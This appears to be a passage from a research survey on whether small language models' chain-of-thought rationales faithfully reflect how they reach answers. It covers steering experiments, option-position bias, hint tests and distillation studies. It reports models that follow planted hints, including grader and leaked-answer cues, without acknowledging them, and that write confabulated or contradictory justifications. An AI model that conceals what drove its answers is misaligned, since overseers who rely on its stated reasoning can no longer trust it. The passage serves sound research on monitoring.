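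To test whether the direction influences the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to its activations at every token it wrote, a technique called steering. A positive multiple pushes toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". For comparison, they also added vectors of the same size in random directions at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$.

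The comparison is necessary because a strong push in any direction can damage a model's reasoning. On a two-option task, a model that can only guess will flip half of its answers. The random pushes did level off at about 50%. An earlier version of the paper, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reported in its abstract that steering flipped over 50% of answers, but the current abstract uses only the word "often". The probe direction flipped more answers than random directions for every model and task, which is more informative than the flip rate alone. The gap was largest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

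Steering also changed the rationales. One sports question asked whether a sentence that wrongly connects the footballer Lionel Messi with basketball was plausible. Without steering, the model stated a true premise and correctly called the sentence implausible. When Cox and colleagues steered it toward "yes", it confabulated the premise that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and called the sentence plausible.

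In other rationales, the conclusion did not follow from the stated reasons (non-entailment). For example, when a prompt stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, Gemma 2 2B repeated this correctly but then labeled the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

A judge model, GPT-5-mini, classified the rationales in which steering had produced a wrong answer. In a random sample of 200, it labeled 47 as confabulation alone, 40 as non-entailment alone, and 108 as both. Confabulation alone, as in the Messi example, is therefore a real pattern but not the typical one. Cox and colleagues call the combination hallucination, which differs from ReTraceQA's use of the word. The combination became more common as they steered more strongly. When the judge classified the same 200 rationales again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

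Cox and colleagues consider two other explanations for the flips, one of which is that steering breaks the model's reasoning. The confabulated rationales are evidence against this, since a model with broken reasoning would be unlikely to choose the one false claim about Messi that supports the new answer.

The other explanation is that steering changes what the model writes about the facts, and the text then determines the answer. If steering makes the model treat Messi as a basketball player, its rationale could accurately describe how it reasoned from that false belief. Confabulated rationales alone are consistent with either explanation. Cox and colleagues argue against this one by citing non-entailment, where the answer changes although the text doesn't support the change. The sample supports their argument more strongly than the 40 pure cases suggest, because the judge found that the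 conclusion didn't follow in 148 of the 200 rationales.

Cox and colleagues pushed at every token, including the ones that state the answer, so some of the effect may come from pushing directly on the final choice. They acknowledge this and don't claim to have edited a commitment the model made before writing. Stopping the push before the answer would separate the two effects, but they leave that to future work.

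They also pushed answers only from right to wrong, and the reverse appears to be harder. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes 29 steering set-ups that failed to correct Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes, although a probe could partly predict whether an answer was right. Turning a right answer into a wrong one is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the mechanism that produces the answer.

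### Early answers that the text can override

Cox and colleagues also ran two experiments on the text itself, using 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. In one, they replaced the rationale with an ellipsis and made the model answer at once. The models could usually reach the same answer without the rationale. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. Both exceptions were on the sports task, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32%.

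These rates may be too low. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B was right 83.2% of the time with a rationale and 72.4% of the time when the prompt asked for a direct answer. So at least 13% of the answers it got right with a rationale must have been wrong without one (10.8 ÷ 83.2), yet the ellipsis changed none of the 50. Chance would produce that about once in a thousand samples. A more likely cause is that the prompts differed. The worked examples included reasoning in the ellipsis prompt but not in the direct-answer prompt, and Cox and colleagues expected that reasoning to make the task easier.

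In the other experiment, GPT-5 made small edits to each rationale so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On the anachronisms task, this flipped between 52% and 78% of each model's answers. The probes had predicted answers almost perfectly on this task, and removing the rationale had changed few of them. So a misleading rationale could often change an answer that the model had settled on early and would have given without any rationale.

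This fits the idea that a leaning acts partly through the text. When a model writes its own rationale, the leaning influences the text, so the two usually point to the same answer. A probe can then predict the answer very well even if the model ultimately relies on its rationale. Only an outside edit puts the two in conflict. "Settled" is a little too strong for such an answer, which Cox and colleagues describe as open to revision.

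A model that keeps its answer despite a planted mistake may still rely on its own rationales. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) altered digits in the written additions of GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model. On average, the next step followed the altered digit only 39.3% of the time. The model followed the change more often when they made it in the middle layers instead of the text. They suggest that the early layers detect the mistake and the model then stops relying on the faulty step. The model could have relied on the same step if they hadn't altered it. Models under 10 billion parameters may be worse at detecting such mistakes, which would make this less of a problem when testing them.

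### Arithmetic gives little sign of an early answer

If a model can't do a calculation without writing out the steps, it can't lean toward the right answer beforehand. The ICML study found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, and *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought* reported a similar result with Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Its questions were short chains of arithmetic with three options, so chance was 33.3%. The models scored between 33.6% and 49.3% when they answered directly. When they wrote a rationale first, all but the smallest scored above 79%.

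Linear probes on the rationale's tokens predicted the answer barely better than chance until the model had calculated the final number. When asked for its answer partway through the rationale, the model also did little better 60% to 80% of the way through than at the start. On these questions, the model seems to reach its answer through the steps it writes.

The probe result is weaker evidence than the accuracy scores. On CommonsenseQA, where the models needed their rationales much less, the same kind of probe largely failed even at the end of the rationale, so it may just have been a poor detector. It also used tokens in the rationale, while Wong and colleagues found the winning position most easily at the end of the options.

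The same experiments show how letter bias can make a model's beliefs seem to change during its reasoning. The smallest model chose C on 74% of the questions when it answered directly, and the favoured letter sometimes changed from one sentence of the rationale to the next. Probes trained on these intermediate answers mostly learned which letter the model tended to favour at each point. The apparent changes in belief largely disappeared once the training data was balanced across letters.

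### Strong beliefs and one-sided rationales

Early answers also differ in strength. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared the strength of a model's first belief with what it went on to write. The title refers to people's tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what they already believe. Wan and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, and measured the strength of belief by the entropy of the direct answer, which shows how evenly the model spreads its probability over the $n$ options:

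$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i \log P_i.$$

$H$ is 1 if all options are equally likely and 0 if one has all the probability. In the sidewalk example, with 67% for salt and 25% for sand, $H$ is about 0.6. If salt had 97% and the other three options 1% each, $H$ would be about 0.1, which indicates a strong belief.

The most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA. When its belief was strong, its rationales were shorter and more often described one option as the best. They contained more about the favoured option and less about why the others were wrong, and were more likely to support the direct answer. When the model was confidently wrong at the start, it usually stayed wrong. Most mistakes on such questions arose while it wrote the rationale, not when it chose an option afterwards.

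These correlations may simply reflect question difficulty. Easy questions tend to produce both strong beliefs and short explanations, because there is little to discuss. Wan and colleagues also averaged the questions in groups before computing the main correlations, which reduces noise but can make a relationship look stronger than it is for single questions.

Their experiment with exchanged rationales is more convincing. They gave each model a rationale, written by another model, for an option other than the one it had chosen when answering directly. They kept only rationales with enough information to answer the question. On CommonsenseQA, OLMo2-7B accepted the rationale's option 78% of the time when its own belief was weak and 50% when it was strong, compared with 83% and 51% for Mistral-7B. The questions in the two groups still differ, but here the models more often rejected an argument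 they had not written when their own belief was strong.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment that used steering to change a reasoning model's confidence directly after the model had proposed a wrong answer. Raising its confidence made it less likely to recover the right answer, while lowering its confidence made recovery slightly more likely.

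Strong beliefs may also help explain why some models gain little accuracy from writing a rationale. Mistral-7B had the strongest beliefs on nearly every dataset, and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 71.1% to 69.0% when it wrote a rationale. OLMo2-7B had weaker beliefs, and its accuracy rose from 62.3% to 76.6%.

### Following the answer's probability step by step

The studies so far compare a model before and after its rationale. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, also measured what happens in between. They split each rationale into steps $r_1, \dots, r_N$ and, after each one, asked for an answer and recorded the probability of the letter $\ell_f$ that the model would finally choose:

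$$c_i = p(\ell_f \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_i).$$

Here $c_0$ is the probability before any reasoning. A series such as 0.79, 0.80, 0.82, 0.81 suggests that the rationale had little effect on the choice. In a series such as 0.25, 0.28, 0.31, 0.84, the model reached its answer late.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three types of model on multiple-choice questions covering commonsense, law exams, science and other reasoning. Ordinary instruction-tuned models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters changed their answer in 25% of cases after writing a rationale. Distilled models of the same three sizes, trained to imitate the rationales of a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 65% of cases. Two reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning did so in 24% of cases, but both have 32 billion parameters, so that result is weak evidence about small models.

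The instruction-tuned models gave the same answer with and without a rationale on 75% of the questions. Much of this agreement could occur without post-hoc reasoning. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would both be right on 64% of questions.

If a model reconsiders its answer and then returns to it, its probability curve should show some movement. For instruction-tuned models, the curves were mostly flat, except on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For distilled models, the probability rose clearly, often in a jump near the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take the late jump as a sign that the model needed the whole rationale. But the last step often states the answer, and a model can copy it from there, so the jump alone doesn't show that the earlier steps mattered.

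Lewis-Lim and colleagues then added a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and examined cases where the model switched to that option. If the cue had settled the answer, the option's probability should have been high before the rationale began. In the reasoning models, it was already high, even when the rationale openly credited the cue. In the distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the probability often rose during the rationale, which suggests that the rationale helped move the model to its answer even though it never acknowledged the cue.

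## Answers driven by cues the rationale leaves out

The remark about a Stanford professor is a cue, a feature of the prompt that influences the model's answer but has no bearing on which answer is correct. Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted this one, but ordinary multiple-choice questions also contain cues, such as the order of the options or differences in their wording. The rationale usually discusses only the subject of the question, so readers can't learn from it which cue influenced the answer.

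### The letter and position of an option

A model that picks D too often may favour the letter itself (letter bias) or the last place in the list (position bias). *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that letter bias arises because some letters are more common than others in ordinary text, and position bias because the model has read the last option most recently. In a normal test the two biases look the same, because D always comes last.

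*PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that got 84% of 50 questions right but chose D 22 times, when an even spread would be 12 or 13. To correct this, its developers asked each question three times with the option texts moved to different letters, then took the majority answer. On a separate set of questions, this changed two answers, both from wrong to right. The method averages out the bias but can't show whether it is toward the letter D or the last position, because D is last in every version. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters while leaving the options in place.

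Models differ in which answer position they choose most often. *SCOPE* (2025) found that in tests with four options, Llama models most often chose the first option, while Claude 3 Haiku most often chose the last.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the position of the correct answer affects accuracy at different model sizes. They ran each model four times on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects, with the correct answer always at A in one run, and always at B, C or D in the others. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst accuracy over the four runs.

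| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five worked examples | With a rationale | With a rationale, five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

A simple calculation helps to interpret these gaps. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, choosing position $k$ with probability $g_k$. Its accuracy when the correct answer is at $k$ is $K + (1-K)\,g_k$, so the gap is

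$$(1-K)\,(g_{\max} - g_{\min}).$$

A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing A for 40% of its guesses and each other letter for 20%, has a gap of 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 points. A model that knows 90% and guesses the same way has a gap of only 2 points. Large models may therefore look less biased partly because they guess less. By this reasoning, position decided at least 57% of Qwen3-1.7B's direct answers when the prompt included worked examples. The examples probably contributed, because their correct answers may not have been spread evenly over the letters.

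Both small models had a smaller gap when they wrote a rationale. Writing evidently changed some answers that position would otherwise have decided, which is a point in favour of the rationales. The improvement was less complete outside English, where Qwen3-1.7B still had gaps of 12.8 to 20.1 points in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The study scored only the letters, so it doesn't show whether any rationale mentioned the position of an option. (A letter bias also inflates the same-answer rate, the share of questions on which the direct answer and the answer after a rationale agree, so that rate needs a correction of its own.)

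### Options that give the answer away

Researchers can delete the question to test whether the options alone reveal the answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve models this way on three datasets. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of grade-school science questions right from the options alone.

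One question asked which object could best demonstrate an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Shown the options without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

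Balepur and colleagues also read 180 rationales that three of the models had written without seeing the question. Some recalled facts about the options or eliminated false ones, and some tried to work out the original question. When a rationale included a guess at the question, the guess matched the original 83% of the time if the model's answer was right and 9% if it was wrong. They conclude that success without the question is not always a flaw, since reconstructing a question takes knowledge and skill.

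A model can use such a strategy without reporting it in the rationale, but this experiment made reporting easy. The prompt told the models to use any strategy they needed, and without a question they had little to write about except the options. In a normal test, a model could pick an option because it is the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen, and still write about combustion. The researchers checked that the rationales were informative, partly by showing that models usually gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but a post-hoc rationale would easily pass that check.

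None of the twelve models is known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the evidence for small models is indirect. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that small models lost more accuracy than large ones when they had to answer without the options. This could reflect a greater reliance on giveaways in the options, or on legitimate elimination. Anyone with a small model can test for giveaways directly by running the same items with and without the question text. If the model picks the same option both times, the question may have played little part in the choice.

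### How the hint test works

With natural cues, it is hard to know which answers they changed. The hint test avoids this by planting a cue that the researcher controls:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint toward a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
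4. Count how many of the rationales in those cases mention the hint.

If $s$ answers switch to the hinted option and $m$ of their rationales mention the hint, the mention rate is

$$\frac{m}{s}.$$

Many papers call this the faithfulness rate, which takes for granted that mentioning a hint is the same as being faithful.

Some answers would have switched anyway, because the model draws its tokens at random or because any added text affects its answers. Suppose a small model answers 400 questions with four options each. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 100 questions and to one of the other two options on 40. Of the 100 rationales for the hinted option, 30 mention the hint, so the raw mention rate is 30%.

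The 40 stray switches give an estimate of the effect of chance. They are spread over two options, or 20 per option, so about 20 of the 100 switches to the hinted option probably had nothing to do with the hint. That leaves 80 that the hint caused, and the corrected rate is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. With $n$ options and $o$ stray switches, the formula is

$$\frac{m}{s - \dfrac{o}{n-2}}.$$

This assumes that a rationale never mentions the hint when the switch happened by chance. If five of the 30 mentions came from chance switches, the rate would be 25 ÷ 80, or 31%. The hint may also redirect answers that would otherwise have switched to another option, which makes $o$ too small. A better control is to replace the hint with a neutral sentence of similar length and count how many answers switch to the option the hint suggested.

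### How often models mention the hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, described by Barez and colleagues, the correct option in a prompt's worked examples always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Their rationales never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers. The lopsided examples that may have misled Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU would be an accidental version of the same cue.

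In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, applied the test to models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

Other studies of DeepSeek-R1 found much higher mention rates, 59% in Chua and Evans (2025) and 74.8% in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's figure to his more explicit hints, possible changes to the model in the meantime, and a judge that accepted more as an acknowledgment. A mention rate evidently depends on the wording of the hint and the judge's instructions as well as on the model.

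Young's study is the most useful of these for small models because its twelve open-weight reasoning models include OLMo-3-7B and Nemotron-Nano-9B. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. On average, OLMo-3-7B switched to the hinted option in 26.3% of hinted runs and Nemotron-Nano-9B in 24.9%. When they switched, they acknowledged the hint 56.9% and 60.9% of the time, respectively, compared with 69.7% across all twelve models. Each of these two models therefore changed its answer to match a hint without acknowledging it in roughly one hinted run in ten. Young found no strong relationship between acknowledgment rate and model size.

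The type of hint mattered a great deal. The last column below, calculated from Young's figures, is a rough correction for chance.

| Hint | Switches, all models | Hint acknowledged | After correction, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 50% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 59% |
| Hidden data in the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 80% |
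| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 83% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 84% |

Young did not correct for chance, but we can estimate its effect from his sixth hint, which added no text and only moved the target option to position A. Only 186 of 5,976 runs switched to the target under this hint, so models probably rarely switch to a particular wrong option without a written hint. Subtracting 186 from each row makes little difference for the hints with the most switches, but chance may account for more than a quarter of the switches for the first hint. These figures are averages over all twelve models, and the weakest models may switch by chance more often.

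Young suggests that models acknowledge social pressure less readily than rule-breaking, perhaps because training encourages them to flag unethical behaviour. But the result for the professor hint depends heavily on the judging method. For the rates above, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the rationale depended on the hint to reach its answer. A second method searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other judge models. With that method, the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%, presumably because the keyword search also counted rationales that only mention the professor in passing.

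For OLMo-3-7B, the second method gives 80.2% instead of 56.9%. Young's figures don't support his claim that the models' relative ranking is stable across the two methods. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh to first, and OLMo-3-7B overtakes the 32-billion-parameter model in its family.

Reasoning models write a long rationale and then a short final response, and many products display only the response. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the rationales acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses did.

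Small models without this kind of reasoning training do worse. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on three multiple-choice datasets. They used the professor hint, metadata containing a hidden answer, and black squares that marked the answer in the worked examples and in the question. For every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80% of the rationales for switched answers didn't mention the hint.

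Their judge, a 20-billion-parameter model, found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. These errors roughly cancel in the total, since 100 reported mentions would correspond to about 116 real ones (100 × 0.36 ÷ 0.31). The low overall rate may therefore be about right, even though the labels on individual rationales are unreliable.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

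A model computes its answer in many parallel steps, and any short explanation has to leave most of them out. Zaman and Srivastava therefore think that a rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete but still accurate about the steps it does describe, and that their own result doesn't show that the rationales are unfaithful. They point out that many of the same rationales, more than half in some models, are classified as faithful by other tests, which delete the rationale or erase its steps from the model.

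They also tried giving each model more chances to mention the hint. For each question they generated 128 rationales and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. If $c$ of the $n$ remaining rationales mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen rationales does so is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If 2 of 10 rationales mention the hint, for instance, the chance that at least one of four chosen at random mentions it is 67%. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 90% at $k = 16$, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. With the other two hints, extra attempts had little effect.

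Zaman and Srivastava argue that this rise reflects incomplete reporting rather than occasional, random faithfulness. The measure can't distinguish the two, because it rises with $k$ as long as some rationales mention the hint. If each rationale had an independent 13.4% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would also be 90%. The flat results for the other hints are consistent with mention rates close to zero. More attempts also give an unreliable judge more chances to report a mention that isn't there, and users normally read only one rationale.

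Their strongest evidence comes from separating the two paths by which a hint can affect the answer. Let $p(q, r)$ be the probability of the hinted option given a question $q$ and a rationale $r$, and let $q_h$ and $r_h$ be the question with the hint and the rationale the model writes in response to it. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(q_h, r) - p(q, r), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(q, r_h) - p(q, r),$$

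averaged over the questions. In the sidewalk example, suppose sand has a probability of 10% with the original question and rationale. Adding the professor's remark but keeping the old rationale raises it to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Removing the remark and substituting the rationale that the model wrote after reading it raises the probability to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect through the rationale was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the rationales didn't mention the hint. This effect was larger than the direct effect on two datasets for Llama-3-8B, but smaller on two for Gemma-3-4B. The models' answers therefore depended partly on their rationales, which agrees with what Lewis-Lim and colleagues saw in small distilled models. This dependence doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because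 a rationale can still leave out that its argument came from the professor's remark.

Barez and colleagues reply that a faithful rationale must be complete, at least about the critical causes of the answer. The test keeps only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so the hint is a critical cause in each of them. They acknowledge Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. Jia and colleagues similarly treat completeness as part of faithfulness, and describe exploiting a hint without mentioning it as a failure of completeness.

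Much of this dispute is about the word "faithful". Both sides agree that the rationale left out something that changed the answer, and anyone deciding whether to believe the answer would want to know about it. Under the definition used here, a rationale that omits such a factor is unfaithful because it does not reflect how the model reached its answer, so Barez and colleagues have the better case. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a low mention rate doesn't make the written steps irrelevant. Their suggestion that models omit the hint for lack of room is less convincing, because in Anthropic's study the rationales that left it out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

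A high mention rate doesn't prove faithfulness either. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model mentioned an expert's opinion in 73% of about 30 selected rationales. They then tried seven ways of locating the opinion's effect inside the model, but none isolated a compact mechanism. They could not confirm that the opinion had affected the answer in the way the rationales described.

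### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Hint tests use artificial prompts, and a rationale that omits the hint could be defended as merely incomplete. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They ask a model "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" If its rationales support Yes both times, or No both times, they contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong.

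For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No in 198 of 200 attempts. In one rationale, it correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. By the same reasoning, it should have answered Yes when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, but it answered No in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Someone who read only one of the two rationales might find it reasonable.

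Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question from each of 15 models. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, for example ten correct answers out of ten on one and three out of ten on the other. The model also had to lean at least 5 points toward Yes or No across all questions of that type, and it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against this leaning.

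The rates of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. An earlier version of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. When they collected more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still qualified as unfaithful.

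Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the pattern to a hidden preference for Yes or No, much like a letter bias on a two-option test. They also consider whether reversing a question changes which facts the model recalls, in which case the rationale could accurately reflect faulty recall. This can't explain pairs in which the model cited the same facts and changed only its argument, as it did in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs per model. Faulty recall remains a possible cause in about half of the pairs, where only the facts changed, for example when a model gave the same film two different release dates. However, they think the changes are too selective to be accidents of memory, and they used probes to find part of the bias in the activations before the rationale began.

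None of the 15 models is known to be small by the definition used here, so the rates don't directly apply to small models. The test would be easy to run on a small model, since it needs only the model's answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead changes details of a prompt to see which ones affect a model's behaviour, and includes an evaluation on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. It reports some rationales that give a false cause, and others that contain no false claims but include so little about what mattered that a reader could not predict the model's action from them.

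## How training shapes the rationales small models write

A small model's rationale can leave out a cue or get facts wrong and still read like a textbook, partly because of the text the model learns from. Much of the data for fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) now comes from larger models. In the usual method, distillation, a large "teacher" model writes rationales and a small "student" model learns to reproduce them. The student can pick up the teacher's style without gaining its knowledge or learning to base its answers on the rationales it writes.

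### Distillation from a teacher

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes two stages. First, the teacher writes a rationale and an answer for each training question. Then the student trains on the question, rationale and answer as one continuous text, adjusting its parameters to make each of the teacher's tokens more likely. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

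$$L = -\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid q, t_{<i}),$$

where $q$ is the question, $t_i$ is the $i$-th token of the rationale and answer, and $t_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it.

Suppose a rationale has 100 tokens and the student gives each of them a probability of 80%. Together they add 22.3 to the loss, while the correct letter adds only 1.4 if the student gives it a probability of 25%. Raising the probability of each rationale token from 80% to 82% would reduce the loss by 2.5, but raising the probability of the correct letter to 100% would reduce it by only 1.4. The loss also weights all words equally, so in "salt lowers the freezing point", a low probability for "lowers" adds as much to the loss as the same probability for "the".

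Student models usually learn from the teacher's text alone, because proprietary models often don't expose their token probabilities and different model families split text into different tokens. If the teacher gave two claims nearly equal probability, the text includes only the claim the teacher wrote and doesn't show that the other was almost as likely.

A student model trained to write a rationale and then an answer can use the rationale to predict the answer, but its loss is just as low if it predicts the answer from the question alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut in *SCOTT* and argue that poor teacher rationales encourage it. They read 100 rationales that GPT-3 had written for StrategyQA and found that 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. One was supposed to explain why petroleum-derived products sometimes enclose aloe, but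 said only that plants consist of cells, cells of molecules and molecules of atoms, which would not help a student predict the answer.

GPT-3 is an old teacher model, and current teachers write much better rationales. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), the main approach to distillation is now to train students on the long rationales of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, although small students learn better from short solutions.

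### Better answers, worse reasoning

Training a small model on a stronger model's rationales does not guarantee that the small model will reason soundly. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, distilled rationales from DeepSeek-V3.2 into Qwen3-8B, using multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, and then tested the student on 1,273 new questions. They gave a judge model, Kimi-K2.6, the question, the correct answer and one step of the student's reasoning at a time, and told it to ignore tone and look only for factual errors. The accuracy column shows how often the most common of 64 sampled answers was right.

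| Model | Accuracy | Steps with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before distillation | 74.7% | 30.6% |
| After distillation from Qwen3-14B | 78.8% | 41.1% |
| After distillation from DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.4% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 itself | not given | 17.3% |

The stronger teacher produced a more accurate student, but one that made more errors in its reasoning. The rate of reasoning errors rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on questions that the student got right both before and after distillation, so wrong answers don't explain the increase.

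The absolute rates depend on the judge, but every judge the researchers tried found an increase. A clinical expert who read 150 steps without knowing their source found errors in 27.4% of the student's steps before distillation, 40.7% after it, and 2.4% of the teacher's. If the sample was split evenly, each source contributed about 50 steps, so the rise in the student's errors could be due to chance, but the gap between student and teacher is too large to be.

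Distillation improved accuracy mostly by changing the majority answer on questions where the vote was close. It corrected 159 wrong majority answers and made 40 right ones wrong. In most of the corrected cases, the right option had already been the runner-up, so the student didn't need much new medical knowledge to score higher.

Jiang, Peng and colleagues think the problem arises when a short answer leaves most of the rationale unchecked and the student can imitate the form of an expert's reasoning without knowing enough to support each claim. Some of their other results fit this explanation. After distillation, errors also rose in Llama-3.1-8B and, to a lesser extent, in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but fell in Mistral-7B, which had started with much lower accuracy. The increase in false steps is well supported for medical questions, but the researchers infer the role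 of imitation from when the increase occurs. They also measured only whether the reasoning was sound, not whether the new errors influenced the answers.

### Training on rationales that are wrong

If a student model learned to answer by following its rationales, wrong rationales in the training data should hurt its accuracy. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), presented at ACL in 2026, tested this using questions about a supplied text, with free answers instead of lettered options. In one example, the text lists a man's jobs with their dates, and the question asks where else he worked while employed at Haigazian University.

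The researchers generated each rationale from a template with two parts that a program could check. The first part classifies the question (here, one job took place "during" another), and the second quotes the fact that answers it. For a second training set, they substituted a wrong classification and a wrong fact but kept the correct answer. A third set contained only the answers. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers after training on each set.

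| Model and dataset | Answers only | Correct rationales | Incorrect rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp QA | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp QA | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

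Training on incorrect rationales led to higher accuracy than training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and lower accuracy in four. The clearest example of correct answers alongside wrong rationales is bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles. After training on incorrect rationales, the two models never quoted the right facts but answered 95% and 86% of the questions correctly.

The other two datasets are harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-1B quoted the right fact in 73.6% of its CoTemp rationales even after training on wrong facts. On MARCO, both models quoted the right passage more often after training on wrong passages than on right ones. Either the scoring was generous or the training didn't make the rationales as wrong as intended.

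Even training on correct rationales did not link the rationales to the answers. On bAbI, the model gave a right answer after a flawed rationale on 71.5% of test questions, and a right answer after a correct rationale on only 22.6%. The abstract's headline figure is that correct rationales led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. This is weaker evidence of a disconnect than it sounds, because the figure is a share of all problems and will be low whenever correct rationales are rare.

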